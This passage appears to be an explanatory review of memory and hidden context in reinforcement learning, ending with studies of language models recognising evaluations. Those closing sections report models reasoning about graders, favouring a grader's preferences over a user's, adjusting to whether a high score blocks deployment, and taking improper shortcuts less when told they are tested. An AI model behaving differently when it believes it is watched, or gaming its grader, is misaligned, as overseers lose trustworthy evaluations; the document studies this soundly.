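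An agent of any architecture needs memory to get a return above 0.5 in either maze, but the 250-step cut-off is specific to particular LSTMs trained with one method.

Agents may also fail to learn to remember when doing so adds little to their reward. In an image-based task, Ni and colleagues' agents saw a colour, spent a long time collecting apples, and earned a bonus if they then chose the matching door. When the apple phase was long, both architectures chose the right door only about a third of the time, as a memoryless agent would, though the transformers collected many more apples. If the apples are worth 90 and the bonus is 10, an agent that collects every apple but guesses among three doors loses, on average, less than 7% of the available reward.

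LSTM agents needed less experience than transformers to learn most of the tasks that hid either the positions or the velocities of a simulated body. In these tasks, a few recent steps supply most of the missing information.

### Showing that memory raised the reward

An agent with memory may score highly for reasons other than remembering, because a memory module also adds parameters and changes how the network trains. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* therefore recommends comparing agents that differ as little as possible except in their information. One sees only the current observation, one also has memory, and one receives more of the state directly. If the extra state information raises the reward, the task is "memory improvable", and a good memory might close the gap between the memoryless agent and the better-informed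 one.

The better-informed agent is a fair comparison only if an agent with memory could match its score. In the suite's version of Battleship, the agent fires at a ten-by-ten grid and observes only whether its latest shot hit. An agent that saw the ships would outperform any agent relying on memory, because past shots don't fully reveal where the remaining ships are. The suite instead uses the average score of an optimal policy based on beliefs about the ships' positions.

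The other tasks hide information in different ways. In RockSample, the agent tests rocks with a sensor that is less reliable at a distance, and has to remember which ones are worth collecting. In the mazes, it sees only the three-by-two block of squares in front of it. In two simulated walking tasks, it receives velocities but not positions. In Crafter, a survival game, the designers crop the agent's inventory out of the image, so it has to remember what it is carrying. The T-maze serves as a check because its best possible return is known to be $4\gamma^{n+1}$ for a corridor of length $n$.

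The designers trained two recurrent agents and a transformer, with 30 runs for each setting. All three earned more reward than the memoryless agent and less than the agent given more state information. This is good evidence that memory raised the reward in these domains and that none of the agents made full use of the history. It is weak evidence of how often memory matters elsewhere, because the designers chose the tasks and tuned the settings so that the gap would appear. They also left out one maze because it was too hard for all three methods.

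Checks on older benchmarks show why the comparison is necessary. In simulated locomotion with velocities hidden, recurrent agents sometimes beat memoryless agents that saw the full state, for example on a four-legged "ant". The memoryless agents already had the velocities, so recovering them can't explain the recurrent agents' advantage, and something else about the recurrent network must have helped.

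In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) turn this comparison into two measurements. Every game in their collection has a fully observable and a partially observable version, with the same underlying rules and image format. The "observability gap" is the return of an agent with memory in the full version minus its return in the partial version. The "memory bias" is the return of the agent with memory minus that of a memoryless agent, both in the full version. Memory should give no advantage there, so any difference comes from side effects of adding it.

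An earlier version of the study gives average returns, on a scale with a maximum of 1, for a network without memory and one with a linear recurrent unit. These are the results on the hardest settings:

| Game | No memory, full view | No memory, partial view | Recurrent, full view | Recurrent, partial view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole) | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Navigator (find treasure) | 0.94 | −0.07 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
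| Battleship | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Minesweeper | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Autoencode (repeat cards backwards) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

In CartPole, memory recovered everything that the memoryless agent lost when part of the state was hidden. In Navigator, it recovered less than half. In Minesweeper, the recurrent agent led by 0.06 with the partial view, but it also led by 0.05 with the full view, so most of its advantage probably had nothing to do with remembering.

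In Autoencode, the agent must reproduce a sequence of cards in reverse. The memoryless agent scored the same with either view. Forgetting therefore can't explain the recurrent agent's failure, since an agent with nothing to remember also failed.

Adding memory can also badly hurt performance. With the full view of the hardest Navigator, a recurrent version of a transformer scored −0.45, while the memoryless network scored 0.94. A researcher who tested the transformer only with the partial view might have blamed its poor score on the task's memory demands.

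### Depending on the past without needing it

Wang and colleagues also examined which observations affect a trained agent's value estimates. They measured how much a small change to each observation in a stretch of play would change the value estimate at the end, then expressed each effect as a share of the total. In a fully observable game, the current image is enough to estimate value, so if a network had learned this, its estimate would depend only on the final image.

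The responses were instead spread over the whole history, for every type of memory and in every game, so the estimates depended on images that no longer mattered. The networks in the earlier version of the study could have ignored the past, because they had a connection that bypassed the memory. But training on reward did little to discourage relying on old images, which does no harm as long as those images resemble the ones in training.

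Remembered information can do harm later. In a small CartPole experiment, researchers added random noise to a single observation and left later observations unchanged. Fifty steps later, the noise could still change the agent's preferred action. In a test at 100 steps, it still distorted the agent's value estimates but did not change its preferred action. The experiment is a proof of concept, since it covers one simple game.

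The measure records only how sensitive an estimate is to small changes, which can shift the estimate without changing which action looks best. Still, these agents used the past in games where an optimal policy does not need it, so finding that an agent's estimates depend on its history does not show that the task requires memory.

### Replacing an outdated memory

In the ordinary T-maze, the agent can store the signal once and keep it. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) joins several T-mazes together. A new signal appears at the start of each corridor, and only that signal matters at the next junction. An agent that guesses at every junction completes three corridors one time in eight and ten corridors about one time in a thousand.

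They compared an LSTM with three newer designs. Fast and Forgetful Memory stores traces that fade exponentially. Stable Hadamard Memory stores a matrix and learns which of its entries to strengthen or weaken. GTrXL is a transformer that also keeps some of its earlier internal results. The table shows success rates averaged over ten training runs:

| Corridor length | Number of corridors | LSTM | Fast and Forgetful | Stable Hadamard | GTrXL | No memory |
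|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Always 5 | 3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 17% | 24% |
| Always 5 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 23% | 61% | 0% |
| Random, 1 to 5 | 1 | 100% | 92% | 55% | 47% | 26% |
| Random, 1 to 5 | 3 | 100% | 43% | 4% | 15% | 1% |
| Random, 1 to 5 | 10 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A short calculation suggests why random lengths might defeat a memory that fades at a fixed rate. Suppose an agent adds up the signals, counting left as 1 and right as −1, and everything fades by a factor of 0.9 per step. With corridors of five steps, each signal has 0.59 times the weight of the one after it. If the latest signal is left and the three before it were right, the total is proportional to

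$$1-0.59-0.35-0.21=-0.15,$$

so the agent turns right. Faster fading solves this. At 0.8 per step, the latest signal always outweighs all the earlier ones together. But if several corridors happen to be only one step long, the old signals have had no time to fade and the problem returns. An LSTM can set its forget gate to 0 whenever a new signal appears, however long the last corridor was. Fast and Forgetful Memory is more elaborate than a single running total, so this illustrates the difficulty without proving that it caused the failures.

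Shchendrigin and colleagues tested the role of gates by comparing an LSTM with a GRU and a plain recurrent network without gates. They trained each network on one kind of maze and tested it on others. The plain network handled only a few of the changes. The GRU handled different numbers of corridors and, to a limited extent, different lengths. The LSTM handled new lengths best. They conclude that a learned forgetting mechanism may be the key to rewriting memory.

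That conclusion fits fixed-size memories better than it fits the task. A transformer with a long enough context could store every signal and look up the most recent one without erasing anything, so GTrXL's low scores do not show that it lacked the capacity. It completed ten fixed corridors 61% of the time, far above chance, but did no better than guessing when there was only one. Ni and colleagues' transformers, which used a different learning algorithm, remembered a single signal for 1,500 steps. GTrXL's low scores look like the result of unstable training, which Shchendrigin and colleagues also suspect.

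The LSTM also made errors when every corridor was ten steps long, averaging 69% with five corridors and 83% with ten. It scored 98% or more when the lengths were random, up to ten steps. Perhaps the occasional short corridor let it learn the rule in an easy case before it had to hold a signal for longer.

A second task, Color-Cubes, requires more than remembering the latest signal. The agent has to fetch cubes of named colours from a five-by-five grid while other cubes jump to new positions, and it sees the colours only at certain moments. With one cube to fetch, the LSTM succeeded 52% of the time and the three newer designs succeeded every time, which reverses their ranking in the mazes. With three cubes, every agent scored zero. Shchendrigin and colleagues suggest that the agents' memories fail when a task requires more than forgetting. No agent in the comparison saw the colours throughout,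 so the zeros could also mean that three cubes are too hard for these learning methods even when there is nothing to remember.

### When short delays hide a missing memory

Shchendrigin and colleagues' corridors require an agent to remember for at most ten steps. Testing longer memory takes more care, because a task that looks long may contain many short delays. Cherepanov and colleagues demonstrate this with a transformer agent that sees a cue in a corridor and has to use it at the far end. The delay is always 22 steps in one version of the task and varies between 7 and 22 in the other.

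With a context length of 22, the transformer's context still includes the cue when the agent has to choose, but a context length of 14 is too short to include a cue from 22 steps earlier. Agents with either context length had high success rates when the delays varied. When the delay was fixed, only the agent with the shorter context failed.

An agent can score well on a test with mixed delays without long-term memory. If all 16 delays from 7 to 22 steps were equally likely, half of them would fit within 14 steps. An agent that succeeded in those episodes and guessed with even odds in the rest would score 75% without remembering anything beyond its context. Cherepanov and colleagues therefore propose that even the shortest delay in a test of long-term memory should be longer than the agent's context length.

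They also compared a transformer and an LSTM on T-mazes longer than those in training. The transformer failed on corridors longer than the ones it had trained on, while the LSTM could carry the signal further. The transformer did better on the training lengths themselves. It scored 100% at 300 steps, compared with 87% for the LSTM, whose performance collapsed at 600 and 900. Testing only the training lengths would therefore favour the transformer, though the LSTM might be the better choice for longer corridors.

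Both of these agents learned from recorded episodes instead of trying actions themselves. The results are evidence of what the architectures can retain, but they do not show that either agent would learn to store the signal through trial and error.

Cherepanov and colleagues call memory "long-term" only when it reaches beyond the agent's context length, so a transformer that looks back 1,500 steps within its context has only short-term memory by their definition. This is a sensible way to classify mechanisms, but the difference does not matter when asking what an agent needs, because both kinds are internal memory.

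### Leaving the memory untrained

One way to avoid the difficulty of learning what to store is to leave the memory untrained. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, give an agent a recurrent unit with fixed random weights. Training adjusts only the layers around it, which learn to use whatever the unit happens to retain. For image tasks, training also adjusts the layers that process the image before it reaches the memory.

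This can work because a random recurrent unit still responds differently to different histories. In the linear recurrent unit, each stored number fades at its own rate, much like a set of the memory traces Eberhard and colleagues proposed. The trained layers only have to learn a combination of these numbers that distinguishes red from green.

Wang, He and Jin report that agents with frozen units recalled information over hundreds of steps and matched fully trained agents on a wide range of tasks, with modest losses on a few. They describe the reduction in trained parameters as more than half. It was as high as 70%, but 47% for one of their four combinations of memory and learning algorithm.

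The result is evidence against the idea that reward has to shape the memory itself in these tasks, but it does not show that agents can do without memory. The frozen unit is still internal memory, because its state changes with every observation and influences the agent's choices.

Some tasks may require training the recurrent units. Wang, He and Jin cite earlier work in which agents with frozen recurrent units failed at tasks that involved counting or accumulating evidence. A fixed random unit also cannot learn when to clear an outdated signal, and the LSTM's trained gates seemed to help with this. Without them, the layers that read the memory would have to separate the latest signal from older ones.

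### Notes written by language models

A language model agent can keep its memory in written notes. On a long task, it reads part of the material, writes notes, discards that part and continues with the notes in its context. The notes work like the writable bits that Peshkin and colleagues gave their cart. Writing a note is an action, so reinforcement learning can reward it.

Suppose a model reads a 500-page file ten pages at a time, rewrites one page of notes after each portion, and earns a reward of 1 for correctly answering a question at the end. The crucial fact is in the third portion, so it has to survive 47 further rewrites. If each rewrite preserves the fact with probability 0.98, it reaches the end 39% of the time. If the probability is 0.999, it reaches the end 95% of the time. This is the same shrinking factor $a^n$ as in the simple T-maze agent, and reliably copying important lines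 corresponds to a forget gate close to 1.

The reward for a good note comes just as late. A simple training method that credits all text in an episode equally will reinforce a useless note whenever the final answer is right. The notes can also contain things that were never in the file, a weakness Toro Icarte and colleagues found in stores that let an agent write anything.

Testing whether memory raised the reward is harder with a language model, because it already has knowledge and skills from earlier training. It may know the answer without reading the file, and it may take decent notes even before reinforcement learning. Suppose it answers 20% of questions correctly without notes, 60% with notes before reinforcement learning, 75% with notes afterwards, and 80% with the entire file in view. Notes then account for up to 55 percentage points of the final score, but reinforcement learning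 added at most 15 points by improving note-taking. Some of those 15 points may come from better answering instead, which one could check by giving the trained model the notes it wrote before reinforcement learning.

The figure for "without notes" also depends on how the experimenter removes them. A model that has learned to rely on notes may do worse when they are deleted than a model that never had any. To find out how much reward an agent can earn without memory, the experimenter has to train a separate agent without it.

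## Recognising which task or situation one is in

The signal in a T-maze shows the context directly for one step, but many contexts are never visible in any single observation. For example, it may take a series of clicks to infer whether a new visitor to a website is a teenager or a pensioner. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) uses a similar example to motivate a model in which the task varies and the agent has to infer which version it faces.

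### Many visible tasks make one hidden one

A contextual Markov decision process is a set of Markov decision processes (MDPs), one for each context $c$, that share the same states and actions. The transition probabilities $P_c$ and the rewards may differ between contexts. The environment sets the context at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the end.

If the agent can see the context, it can learn a separate policy for each one, and none of these policies needs memory. If the context is hidden, the full state is the pair $(c,s)$, but the agent observes only $s$:

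$$\Pr\bigl((c,s')\mid(c,s),a\bigr)=P_c(s'\mid s,a),\qquad o=s.$$

When an agent is not told which of several tasks it is in, its problem is a POMDP, even though each task would be fully observable on its own. *RL for Latent MDPs* (2021) calls this a latent MDP, a special type of POMDP in which the hidden part of the state never changes during an episode.

The belief state is then a probability for each context. Up to a common factor, Bayes' rule gives

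$$b_{t+1}(c)\;\propto\; b_t(c)\,\Pr(s_{t+1},r_t\mid s_t,a_t,c).$$

The agent can use the reward $r_t$ to recognise its task or situation only if its sensors detect it. In many systems, only the learning algorithm receives the reward, so the trained agent cannot use it as evidence.

Hidden contexts can make learning very slow. *RL for Latent MDPs* shows that with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $M$ contexts, a learner may need at least on the order of $(SA)^M$ samples. With ten states and four actions, this is 64,000 for three contexts and about four billion for six, ignoring constant factors. *Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes* (2022) adds that the best policy depends on the history in the worst case, is PSPACE-hard to find and takes exponential space to store.

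Long episodes make the problem easier because the agent has time to identify the context and then act on it. *Tractable Optimality in Episodic Latent MABs* (2022) shows that, in problems with a single state, an agent with long enough episodes can do nearly as well as if it knew the context. In very short episodes the agent may never identify the context, and Hallak and colleagues suggest that it should then aim for the policy with the best worst-case performance.

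### Four pulls on two slot machines

Suppose an agent gets four pulls per episode on a pair of slot machines. One machine pays 1 with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. A coin toss before each episode decides which is which. The agent sees each payout when it arrives, but the machines look the same before every pull.

A memoryless agent has to choose the left machine with the same probability every time. Whatever that probability is, its average reward is 0.5 per pull, or 2 over four pulls.

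An agent that remembers can do better. A win on the left and a loss on the right are equally strong evidence for the left machine, so the agent only has to track a difference between two counts, as in the tiger problem. After one pull, it prefers the right machine or the left one correctly with probability 0.8, and its next pull pays an average of

$$0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68.$$

The second outcome either agrees with the first or cancels it, so it doesn't raise the expected reward of the third pull. After three outcomes, the majority points to the better machine with probability $0.8^3+3\times0.8^2\times0.2=0.896$, and the expected reward of the fourth pull is about 0.74.

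| Pull | Agent told which machine is better | Remembers every outcome | Remembers only the last pull | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Total | 3.20 | 2.60 | 2.54 | 2.00 |

The agent in the fourth column stays with a machine after a win and switches after a loss, so it needs only one bit to record which machine to pull next. With that bit, it gets 90% of the gain from remembering everything.

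In every episode, even the best possible policy falls 0.6 short of an agent that knows the context. Hallak and colleagues make the general point that total regret measured against such an agent grows in proportion to the number of episodes, because each new episode brings some loss before the learner identifies the context, however much it has trained.

In this example every pull is equally informative, so the agent can always choose the machine that looks better. In other problems it has to give up some reward to learn about the context. Suppose one machine always pays 0.6, while the other pays 1 on every pull in half of the episodes and nothing in the rest. The safe machine is better for a single pull. Over four pulls, an agent that tries the uncertain machine first and remembers the result earns an average of 2.9, compared with 2.4 from the safe machine. A memoryless agent should never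 try the uncertain machine, because it can't use what it would learn.

A context may also change during an episode. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) distinguishes this case from contexts drawn once per episode. If the original two machines swap places with probability 0.1 between pulls, a single win leaves the agent 74% sure which machine is better for the next pull, instead of 80%. Outcomes become less informative as they age, so the agent has to give older ones less weight.

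### Adapting with fixed weights

Hallak and colleagues handle hidden contexts in separate stages. Their method clusters past episodes into contexts, explores at the start of each new episode, decides which context it belongs to, and then follows the policy for that context. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, leave all of this to a single recurrent network that they train on reward. Training works as follows:

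1. The environment draws a task at random, and the agent plays several episodes of it. Together these episodes make up a trial.
2. At each step, the network receives the current state, its own last action, the reward, and a flag that marks the end of an episode.
3. The network keeps its internal state from one episode to the next within a trial, and starts afresh in the next trial.
4. The learning algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over the whole trial.

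After training, the weights stay fixed and encode a general way of learning. The network adapts to a new task only through its internal memory, which stores what it has learned about that task. Learned parameters usually store this information.

The review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the network needs no separate reward for exploring, because quickly learning about the task raises its reward in later episodes. In one of Duan and colleagues' tasks, the agent searches a maze for a target that stays in the same place throughout a trial. The agent does best by exploring efficiently in the first episode and using what it found there in the next.

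Duan and colleagues argue that when different tasks require different strategies, the agent "must act differently according to its belief" about which task it is in. They therefore infer that the agent has to integrate all the information it has received. This inference is too strong, because a single difference between counts is enough in the slot machine case.

They tested the method on slot machines whose payout probabilities were random numbers between 0 and 1. A policy that ignores outcomes then earns 0.5 per pull on average, however cleverly it chooses, so the score for random pulls shows what an agent can earn without remembering. The comparison method, the Gittins index, is optimal for a version of the problem with discounting and no time limit:

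| Machines | Pulls | Random pulls | RL² | Gittins index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 83.5 | 82.8 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 438.9 | 463.7 |

The network did clearly worse than the Gittins index only in the largest problem. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins choices, and it matched them. The network therefore had enough memory, but training on reward had not taught it to use that memory fully.

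Results on random MDPs with ten states and five actions followed a similar pattern. After ten episodes of a new task, the network's total reward was 156, compared with 150 for the best purpose-built algorithm. After a hundred episodes, the network was behind, with 1,914 to 1,974.

### A comparison with the best possible learner

A Bayes-optimal agent starts with the correct probability of each possible task and acts optimally on its belief state. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested whether trained recurrent networks behave the same way. They used ten prediction tasks and four two-machine tasks, all simple enough for them to compute the optimum. They trained ten networks per task, with episodes of 20 steps.

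The trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal agent in their predictions and rewards. Networks without recurrence, which saw only a short window of recent steps, did far worse. Widening the window to the whole episode recovered nearly all of the lost performance in some tasks but not in others.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared what the two kinds of agent store. They trained another network to translate one agent's internal state into the other's, then checked whether the second agent produced the same output from the translated state. Translating from the trained network to the Bayes-optimal agent worked well, but the reverse sometimes failed, probably because the trained networks store more than they need. With a biased coin, for example, the Bayes-optimal agent stores the same thing after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because the counts of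 heads and tails are the same. A recurrent network may store something different after each sequence, since nothing in its training favoured merging them.

In the two-machine tasks, the internal states of untrained networks often matched the optimal ones about as well as those of trained networks did. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network gives almost every history its own internal state, from which the translator can recover the counts. Finding the context in a network's internal state therefore doesn't show that training on reward put it there.

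All of this evidence comes from small tasks. Mikulik and colleagues state that their conclusion holds when the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges to it, which may not happen in harder problems. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) reports that networks also trained to predict future observations form internal states closer to the Bayes-optimal beliefs than conventionally trained networks do. This suggests that networks trained on reward alone can represent their situation in many different ways.

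### When limited training hides the task

An agent can need memory even when its observations reveal the full state, if it has not learned to interpret them. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) gives the example of a robot that feeds otters in zoos it has never visited. A map at the entrance identifies the otters' enclosure, so the observation reveals the state. But after training in only a few zoos, the robot may misread a new map. Looking through the windows of each enclosure finds the otters 95% of the time in any zoo, so it is the better strategy if the robot reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly. In the training zoos, where the robot has learned every map, looking through windows only reduces its reward.

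Ghosh and colleagues describe this as an "epistemic POMDP". Many possible environments are consistent with what the agent saw in training. In effect, each test episode takes place in one drawn from this set, and the agent is not told which, so the environment's identity is a hidden context. If the probabilities assigned to the environments are right, the agent's expected return at test time equals its expected return in this POMDP.

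The main example is a guessing task in which the agent sees a picture of clothing and guesses its label. A correct guess ends the episode with a reward of 0, while a wrong guess gives a reward of −1 and the agent has to guess again for the same picture, up to 20 times.

Suppose the agent's training leaves it thinking that a picture shows a shirt with probability 2/3, and a coat or a pullover with probability 1/6 each. If it remembers failed guesses, it should try the labels in order of probability. It then makes an average of

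$$\tfrac16\times1+\tfrac16\times2=0.5$$

wrong guesses. A deterministic memoryless agent says "shirt" every time, and in a third of such cases it is wrong 20 times in a row. The best memoryless policy is random, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that it should choose each label with a probability proportional to the *square root* of the label's probability. Here that means "shirt" half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time.

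| Policy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Work through the labels, remembering failures | 0.5 |
| Guess at random with the best fixed probabilities | 1.7 |
| Repeat the likeliest label | 6.7 |

A visible clock could replace the memory, as in the two-state problem of Singh and colleagues. The agent can decide the order of its guesses as soon as it sees the picture, so it only needs to know how many guesses it has made.

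Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent with a form of Q-learning on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones. The agent repeated its first guess whether it was right or wrong. An agent that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that eliminated failed labels both did better on the new pictures, though all three did equally well on the training pictures.

Once the agent's first guess is right for every training picture, remembering failed guesses adds nothing to its training reward, although it would help a lot on new pictures. Ghosh and colleagues wrote the elimination rule by hand, so the experiment shows that memory helps at test time but not that training produces it. A learner that kept meeting new pictures, as the networks in RL² kept meeting new tasks, would earn more training reward by remembering its mistakes.

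The agent also needs memory here only because it can't label every picture correctly. If it could, it would never need a second guess. Better learned parameters can therefore replace internal memory, which they can't do in the T-maze.

An agent can ignore its uncertainty about which environment it is in if one policy is optimal in every environment it considers possible. Ghosh and colleagues show that it is not enough for the policy to be optimal in nearly every one. Suppose that each press of a button gives a reward of 1 in 99% of the possible environments and −200 in the rest, while not pressing gives 0. Always pressing is optimal in 99% of the environments, but its average reward is −1.01 per press, so a memoryless agent should never press. An agent with memory can press once and stop if the reward is negative. With a discount factor of 0.9, this strategy has an expected return of $0.99\times10-0.01\times200=7.9$.

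For more realistic games, Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalised them for disagreeing. They then combined the four into one policy that keeps any action at least one of them favours. Their theory for this method concerns memoryless policies. On new levels, the combined policy earned more reward than a standard algorithm in three of four games and about the same in the fourth. An agent can therefore recover some of the reward lost to implicit partial observability by hedging its actions, even if the best policy would use memory.

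### Language models that adapt to reward

A language model's context window serves as its internal memory, and its weights normally stay fixed while people use it. When it adapts to a task during a conversation, it does so in the same general way as the networks in RL².

*Reward Is Enough: LLMs Are In-Context Reinforcement Learners* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can improve from numerical rewards alone. The model answers a question and receives a score. The next prompt contains all its earlier answers with their scores, and the model tries again. Song and colleagues consistently found that the answers improved as this record grew, even when the same model produced the scores.

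The record contains both answers and scores, so a model could benefit from rereading its earlier attempts without using the scores. Removing or shuffling the scores would separate the two effects. Scores that the model gives itself add no outside information about the task, so improvement in that condition shows that the model can use its own judgement better over several attempts, not that it has discovered a hidden rule.

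### Recognising a test

Researchers have measured whether language models can tell when they are being tested. A model can seldom tell from a single observation, because a test may look like ordinary work. It has to infer this from details spread over a long task.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models for risky behaviour, reported such a measurement for an experimental training run of the reasoning model o3. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) gives more detail. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities, before any safety training. Over the run, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned in its written reasoning that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on capability tests.

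Two details suggest that reward did not teach the model to recognise tests. The model did not train on alignment tests, so reward could not have directly favoured recognising them. When the researchers asked the model afterwards to tell tests from real use, its accuracy did not significantly improve during the run. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that the model may have become more inclined to mention that it might be in a test, rather than better at detecting tests.

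They also measured a wider category they call metagaming, which is any reasoning about scoring or monitoring that lies outside the story the task presents. Metagaming rose on both alignment and capability tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the rise, because metagaming also rose in a scenario where reasoning length stayed about the same.

In another scenario, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that it would not be deployed if it scored above a threshold or, in a second version, below it. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly over training only in the version where a high score would prevent deployment. How much the model reasons about its context therefore depends on what is at stake. But the experiment varied the stakes in the test, not the rewards in training, so it doesn't show which training rewards produced this reasoning.

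Written reasoning is also an incomplete measure. Between the end of this run and the released model, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in one scenario and rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in another. Schoen and Nitishinskaya note that a fall could mean the model relies less on such reasoning or merely writes less of it down.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

For the argument from reward, a context matters only if the agent acts on it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* by training two copies of a model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader, which is the system that scores the model's answers, rewards one coding style, while another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite style. For the second copy, they swapped the two preferences. If the first copy then uses the first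 style 80% of the time and the second copy uses that same style 30% of the time, the model favours the grader's preference by 50 percentage points.

This gap tended to grow from the early to the late stages of an o3 reinforcement learning run, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed comparatively flat and near zero. In two tests of honesty, the late-stage model's behaviour also depended much more on its beliefs about the grader than the early-stage model's did. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose preferences they had set through training, and on short programming tasks it identified the right authority each time.

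This is better evidence about reward than a count of remarks in the model's reasoning, because the researchers changed the belief and observed the effect on behaviour. But it covers one training run, and the researchers put the belief in the model's learned parameters, so the result does not measure how well the model uses its current history to infer which rules apply.

Later figures show that recognising a test and knowing what it rewards are different abilities. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' behaviour in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar cases from real use. The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. The model succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where it correctly inferred that the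 test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where it inferred the opposite goal, resisting malicious instructions.

All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 points. So recognising that they were in a test did not help the models when they misjudged the narrower context that determined the right action. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the models' beliefs, because the cases that led them to the wrong inference may also have been harder. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that they could match test and real cases only approximately.

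Other developers' models show a similar rise in recognition, with less clear effects on behaviour. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of evaluations to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. In its 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being in a test significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour. Anthropic also found only modest effects from Claude Opus 4.8's tendency to reason about how someone would grade its output.

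*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post that its author calls very tentative, reports a larger effect. Adding one line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the share only from 57% to 53%. Because the line states the context, the result concerns how the model responds to a context it is told about, not whether it can infer a hidden one.

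### What reward can explain

Reward favours telling tests from real use only if the two call for different behaviour, as in Nayebi's regime corollary. A rise in test recognition during training is therefore not enough to show that reward favoured it. One would also have to show that the training tasks included both contexts and rewarded different behaviour in each.

The grader is a more plausible candidate in these training runs. A language model trains on many kinds of task with different scoring rules. One task may reward code that passes a set of checks, and another may reward a short, exact answer. If the prompt does not state the rules in full, they are a hidden context that calls for different behaviour, and working them out raises the reward. A model that learned to do this might also do it in alignment tests it had not seen before. This would explain why reasoning about scoring rose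 so widely, and why Højmark and colleagues found a growing response to beliefs about the grader in particular. This explanation remains an inference, because none of these studies varied the training rewards while keeping the tasks the same.

Recognition can also arise without reward. A language model's training data includes a great deal of text about tests before reinforcement learning begins, and Mikulik and colleagues found that even untrained networks held information about their tasks. To measure how much reward contributes, an experimenter could train two copies of a model on tasks from two recognisable contexts, rewarding one copy for behaving differently in each context and the other for behaving the same in both. Only a difference in how well the copies could tell the contexts apart would be evidence that reward had favoured recognition, because any ability they shared would be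 a by-product.
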